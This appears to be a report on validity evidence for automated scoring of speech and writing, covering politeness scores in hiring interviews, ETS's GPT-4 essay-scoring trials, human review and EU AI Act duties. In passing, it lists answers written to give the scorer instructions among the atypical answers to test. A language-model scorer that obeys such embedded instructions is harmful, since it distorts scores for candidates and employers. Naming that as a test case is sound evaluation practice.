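If scores follow a normal distribution, there is about a 40% chance that this candidate's true average is above the pass mark. If the candidate had averaged 2 over four such questions, the chance would be about 1%.

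Extrapolating from how people talk in an interview to how they will talk at work is a separate problem that more questions would not solve. Most people try to be polite in an interview, so it shows how politely they can talk when they are trying, but the employer wants to know how they will talk to the tenth angry customer of the day.

The decision needs its own justification even if the other three inferences hold. Rejecting the candidate may be a poor choice if an afternoon of training would teach them to apologise before explaining.

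Kane's approach applies to a particular use of a score, not to the test itself, and more ambitious claims need more support. The claim that an answer contains no apology needs little more than a correct transcript, while the claim that a person should not work in a shop needs all four rows of the table. A vendor's claim that its politeness score is "valid" therefore means very little unless the vendor also names the use.

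Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that the meaning of a score and its use are incompatible concerns, and that combining them under the word "validity" has held back both theory and practice. A politeness score could be perfectly accurate, for example, and still be a bad reason to reject someone for a warehouse job with no customer contact. The distinction is useful because evidence of accuracy can distract an employer from asking whether to use the score at all. An employer has to establish both what the score means and whether its use is justified, even if it doesn't call both of these validity.

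A more practical complaint is that writing out every claim, justification and exception can make a full argument so complicated that people never do the studies. The Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* raises this problem but adds that the approach can be simpler. Four rows are enough to show an employer which study is missing.

### The 2014 testing Standards

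Three American organisations, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA), jointly publish *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition distinguishes five kinds of validity evidence. A politeness score might need evidence like this:

| Kind of evidence | Example for a politeness score |
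|---|---|
| Test content | Experts confirm that the questions let candidates show politeness and that the rubric covers tone as well as wording |
| Response processes | Experts find that the scorer reacts to courtesy and not to answer length or accent |
| Internal structure | Politeness scores on different questions correlate more with each other than with grammar scores |
| Relations to other variables | Candidates with higher scores later receive better ratings for courtesy from customers |
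| Consequences of use | The employer tracks whether service improves and which applicants lose out |

Fairness runs through all five, so a testing company should check each kind of evidence for different groups where it has enough people.

In an ETS paper that applies these categories to automated scoring, Casabianca and colleagues list agreement between human and machine scores as one of several items under internal structure. Most developers of speech scorers report agreement as their main, and often only, evidence. A developer could meet every agreement threshold and still have no evidence to report on consequences or relations to other variables.

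In an ordinary test, the term "response processes" covers how test takers arrive at their answers. ETS extends it to include how raters use the rubric when somebody has to judge those answers. A testing company can ask human raters to think aloud while they score, and a language model can write out reasons for its scores.

The 2014 edition predates modern language models and, according to Casabianca and colleagues, addresses automated scoring in only three places. It is still the latest edition on the organisations' website. In June 2024, they appointed a committee to revise it (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). At a joint session in 2026, AERA and NCME described major proposed changes to the chapters on test development, administration and scoring, and invited comments. In a companion session, they covered the chapters on workplace and educational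 testing, the two most relevant to interview scores and language tests.

### Extra evidence for generative models

In a feature-based system, developers can link each feature to the rubric and fit the weights to human ratings, so experts can examine both the features and the ratings. A language model that scores zero-shot lacks these links to the rubric and to human ratings, because nobody chose its features or trained it to predict a rater's score. Casabianca and colleagues conclude that a generative model needs more evidence than an older engine.

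They want a written justification for the choice of model, based on trials of several models and covering whether the model suits the language of the test. For example, a company that scores doctors' answers might do better with a model trained on medical text. Companies should also report what is in the model's training data and how the model performs on established fairness measures, though this may be impossible if the developer does not publish the information.

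The company should keep the exact wording of its prompts and the results of any alternatives it tried, because even the order of two tasks in a prompt can affect the output. It should also keep records of scored examples and fine-tuning data, which can affect the output too. If all the examples came from native Spanish speakers, the company would need to check carefully how the model scored everyone else.

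Scoring the same set of answers repeatedly shows whether the model is consistent. Casabianca and colleagues suggest setting a limit on acceptable variation, reporting it to people who use the scores, and checking that the variation is no larger for some groups than for others.

Experts should also read the model's written reasons at every score level and compare them with the rubric. Many testing programmes already have annotated benchmark answers for training human raters, so they can have the model score those answers and check whether its reasons match the experts' notes. This is a sensible test that takes little extra work, although a match would not prove that the reasons produced the score.

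Finally, the company should test the model on atypical answers, including those that are off-topic, copied, in the wrong language or written to give the scorer instructions, and show how it handles each type. Such answers are rare, so mistakes in scoring them have little effect on the overall agreement figure.

Writing a prompt for a language model takes an afternoon, but expert reviews are slow and expensive. Casabianca and colleagues warn that an off-the-shelf model may therefore save less money than buyers expect.

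### GPT-4 on three writing tests

To illustrate such evidence, the ETS team used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to score essays from the GRE (which many graduate schools use for admissions), Praxis Core (a test for future teachers) and TOEFL. Trained raters and e-rater, ETS's feature-based engine for writing, had already scored the essays. The table shows agreement as quadratic weighted kappa.

| Test | Essays | GPT-4 and human | e-rater and human | GPT-4 and e-rater |
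|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | 569 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Praxis Core | 357 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| TOEFL | 246 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

On every test, GPT-4 agreed less closely with human raters than the older engine, e-rater, did, though the difference on TOEFL was small. The comparison slightly favored e-rater, because ETS had built it to predict human scores on essays, while GPT-4 received only the question, the rubric and the essay, with no scored examples. Later experiments with scored examples produced no large improvement.

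GPT-4's scores also tended toward the middle of the scale. On the GRE and Praxis, its median score was one point too high for essays that human raters scored 1, 2 or 3, and one point too low for essays they scored 6. The median e-rater score matched the human score at every level except 6. A university that mainly wanted to identify very weak or very strong writers could miss this pattern if it looked only at the overall kappa of 0.76.

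On TOEFL essays, GPT-4 and e-rater had similar agreement with human scores, with kappas that differed by only 0.05, but they gave the same score to only half of the essays. GPT-4 gave 44% of the essays a 3, while e-rater gave half of them a 4. Switching engines would therefore have changed many people's scores.

GPT-4 also had to choose statements from the rubric as reasons for each score. Content experts judged the reasons accurate for 65% of the responses they reviewed. Casabianca and colleagues treat this as some evidence that the model scored essays appropriately. That seems generous, because the reasons were inaccurate for about a third of the responses. At that rate, a practice tool would give a lot of bad advice, and a testing company facing an appeal often could not defend the score with the model's own explanation.

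The researchers paid even less attention to atypical answers. They prompted GPT-4 to give a 0 to off-topic or wholly insufficient answers, and to any answer that would frustrate a high school English teacher. The second instruction is odd because an answer that deserves a 2 could also frustrate a teacher. The researchers did not test how GPT-4 applied either instruction.

They also report having no repeated scores from different dates, no comparison with other tests, no data on consequences and too few essays to compare groups of test takers. They had not yet compared GPT-4's scores with the same people's multiple-choice results. GPT-4's scores should be at least as strongly related to those results as human scores are. They judged the evidence too weak to justify using GPT-4 alone for high-stakes scoring and would have kept e-rater.

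A newer model might do much better on the same essays, but a higher kappa would not show whether the missing evidence would also be favorable.

### Predicting performance outside the test

For hiring, the most important missing evidence is usually whether scores predict how people do the job. Agreement with human raters is a poor substitute. Suppose human politeness ratings correlate at 0.30 with later job performance, and a program correlates at 0.80 with the human ratings. If the program's departures from the human ratings have nothing to do with performance, its scores should correlate with performance at 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24. But the two correlations alone allow any value in this range:

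> 0.80 × 0.30 ± √((1 − 0.80²) × (1 − 0.30²)) = 0.24 ± 0.57

The correlation between the program's scores and actual performance could therefore be as high as 0.81, much better than the human raters achieve, or as low as −0.33, which would mean that people with higher scores tend to perform worse. Neither extreme is likely, but only a study of actual performance can show what the correlation is.

Agreement between two scoring programs does not show that their scores are valid. In Loweimi and colleagues' mental health screening study, two models agreed far more closely with each other than with the speakers' own questionnaire answers. Two vendors' politeness scores could likewise mislead an employer by agreeing with each other without being accurate.

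Comparing speaking scores with scores from another test gives better, though still indirect, evidence. Duolingo's comparison of its speaking tasks with IELTS shows that the scores correspond to those a live examiner gives, but not how people will speak in a seminar or at work. The mock-interview study by Maity and colleagues cannot show that the models' scores predict job performance, because it compared them only with managers' ratings of the same transcripts. Hasan and colleagues found higher communication scores after practice with an AI patient, but they scored conversations with AI patients, not real ones.

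To test whether scores from automated video interviews predict job performance, an employer would need to score all applicants, make hiring decisions without looking at the scores, and wait several months. Supervisors who had not seen the scores would then rate the new employees, or the employer could count customer complaints. Using several outcomes is safer than relying on supervisors' ratings alone. If supervisors and the program share a bias against an accent, the scores will predict the ratings partly because of that bias.

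An employer that has already used the scores to reject people can observe performance only among those it hired, which makes a correlation between scores and performance harder to detect. Suppose that correlation is 0.30 among all applicants, but the people hired have only half the applicants' spread of scores. The correlation among those hired would then be about 0.16, and the employer would need to follow roughly 320 new employees to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A study of 40 could easily find no correlation even if the scores predicted performance, or find a misleadingly high one by chance.

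Unreliable interviews also limit prediction. The agreement of .44 between interviewers who met candidates separately implies that a rating from one such interview could correlate at most about .66 with an outcome, even one measured perfectly. An automated interview might be more consistent because it asks everyone the same questions, but a candidate's performance can still vary from day to day.

Even a real correlation between scores and job performance may not justify rejecting individuals. If the correlation is 0.30, about 60% of applicants with above-average scores would be above-average employees, compared with 50% if the employer picked at random. If the employer rejected everyone with a below-average score, about 40% of those rejected would have been above-average employees. Such a score may be acceptable as one consideration among several when there are hundreds of applicants, but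 it is a weak basis for automatic rejection, especially if the candidate has good references from another employer.

Outside evidence can also contradict one person's score. If the allegations in the complaint against Intuit are true, customers' ratings measured the deaf employee's work better than the software's score did.

### How much evidence each use needs

The stakes and the chance of correcting a mistake determine how much evidence is enough. A rough scale for spoken communication scores could look like this:

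| Use | Evidence needed | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Practice feedback | Reasonable agreement with raters, accurate advice, and no excessive leniency towards weak speakers | Fairly good for fluency, mixed for clinical communication, weak for subtle politeness |
| Scoring with human review | The above, plus stable scores, tests on atypical answers, group comparisons and proof that reviewers catch errors | Best in language tests that combine software with trained raters |
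| Decisions without human review | All of the above, plus prediction of relevant outcomes, a justified pass mark and monitoring of consequences | Incomplete for language tests, very weak for interview politeness |

Practice feedback needs to be accurate about individual answers. A tool that ranks learners well can still fail at this, for example by marking correctly pronounced sounds as errors. The feedback does not need to predict job performance, because the learner can ignore bad advice and try again.

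The validity evidence for language tests and interviews differs partly because their scores are meant to show different things. A language test score mainly has to reflect speaking ability, and testing companies have thousands of human ratings to check it against. An interview score also has to predict behaviour in a particular job. A politeness score that worked for shop assistants might be useless for emergency call handlers, who sometimes need to interrupt.

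People also tend to find new uses for a scoring system. A recruiter who buys software to help candidates practise may start sorting applicants by their practice scores. Evidence that supports using the scores for practice does not justify using them for selection, so the recruiter would need new evidence for the extrapolation and decision inferences.

### Arguments about human review

The strongest practical reason to require human review is that people can notice problems the score does not show. Someone who listens to the recording can tell when the recogniser mistranscribed accented speech or counted a stammer as hesitation. Review also gives rejected candidates someone to appeal to. It produces new human ratings as well, which a company needs to check whether agreement between the system's scores and human ratings has fallen since launch.

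One argument against human review is that reviewers are expensive and disagree with each other, and some are biased. If a program is more accurate than a single rater, a reviewer who overrules it may make the result worse. ETS's essay data give some idea of when a human adds accuracy. Researchers took essays with two human ratings and checked how well different averages predicted the second rating.

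| Scores averaged | GRE | Praxis Core | TOEFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human only | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| e-rater and GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| First human and e-rater | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| First human and GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| All three | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

A company cannot know in advance whether scoring programs or a human rater will better predict a second rater's scores on its own test. On TOEFL, the two programs together predicted the second rater much better than the first rater did, and adding the first rater raised the correlation by only 0.01. On Praxis, the human rater alone did better than any combination, and replacing that rater with the two programs cut the correlation from 0.94 to 0.75.

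The TOEFL result calls for some caution. GPT-4's correlation with the second rater was 0.79 on 123 essays, but its correlation with human ratings was 0.61 on a larger set of 339 TOEFL essays, so the smaller set was probably unusual. Casabianca and colleagues also note that high agreement does not show that the scores agree for the right reasons, and they still want a person to evaluate the scores.

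A more serious objection is that review can become a formality. A reviewer who sees a score of 2 before hearing the answer may listen for faults that justify it. If a program rejects 200 applicants, 40 of them wrongly, and reviewers overturn only 2% of the rejections, they correct at most 4 of the 40 errors. An employer should record how often reviewers change a result, and occasionally give them answers with deliberately wrong scores to see whether they notice.

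Reviewers should also score each recording before they see the program's score. If each recording takes three minutes, checking all 200 rejections would take ten hours, which is little time for a company that has just avoided hundreds of first interviews. Reviewers should check a random sample of successful candidates too, because otherwise they would never find people the program had overrated.

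On balance, mandatory review makes sense for hiring rejections and other decisions that are hard to reverse. The evidence that politeness scores are predictive is too weak to base such decisions on them alone, and flaws in a review process are a reason to improve it. Practice tools do not need a person to check every score. Casabianca and colleagues leave open how little human involvement a high-stakes test could have in future, and whether any evidence could replace comparison with human judgment.

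### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lists many AI systems for education and employment as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to its recitals, technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

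| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on particular AI practices, and a duty concerning staff knowledge of AI |
| July 2026 | Wider permission to use sensitive personal data to detect bias |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses in education and employment |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for systems intended for use by public authorities |

From December 2027, the duties for high-risk systems will include risk management, data governance, technical documentation and human oversight, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*. These duties overlap with a good validity argument but do not replace one. A company could document its system thoroughly and still have no evidence that a politeness score predicts how employees treat customers.

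According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 have to meet the high-risk requirements only if they are substantially modified afterwards. For speech scorers, this exemption could depend on whether a new language model counts as a substantial modification. A new model can change scores considerably even when the product looks the same to users.

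The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out which systems count as high-risk. According to Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026), a hiring tool that materially influences a decision may be high-risk even if a human makes the final choice. A politeness score that determines which recordings a recruiter listens to would be an obvious candidate.

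The draft also treats linked AI systems as one if each system's output influences the decision, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). A speech recogniser that supplies transcripts to a language model would probably fall under this rule. That makes sense for scoring, because a transcript error can keep a candidate from getting the job even if the language model works perfectly.

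General-purpose models can also count as high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* lists instructions, technical documentation and marketing among the materials that affect classification. A vendor that advertises a practice tool as a way to select staff could therefore bring it under the hiring rules. The draft guidelines are not binding, and the Commission has until August 2027 to publish the final version.

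Some of the AI Act's rules already apply. The original bans include one on AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Labeling a candidate's voice "angry" could therefore create a legal problem that scoring only the wording of a transcript would avoid. Employers and vendors must also take steps to help their staff understand AI, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the amended law does not require them to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Useful training for a recruiter who reviews scores would include listening to recordings that the program scored wrongly.

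The change to the rules on sensitive data could make fairness audits easier. Providers and users of AI systems may now process data such as ethnic origin or disability when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The safeguards Orrick lists include trying non-sensitive or synthetic data first, restricting access and deleting the data promptly. The new provision permits such checks but does not itself require them.
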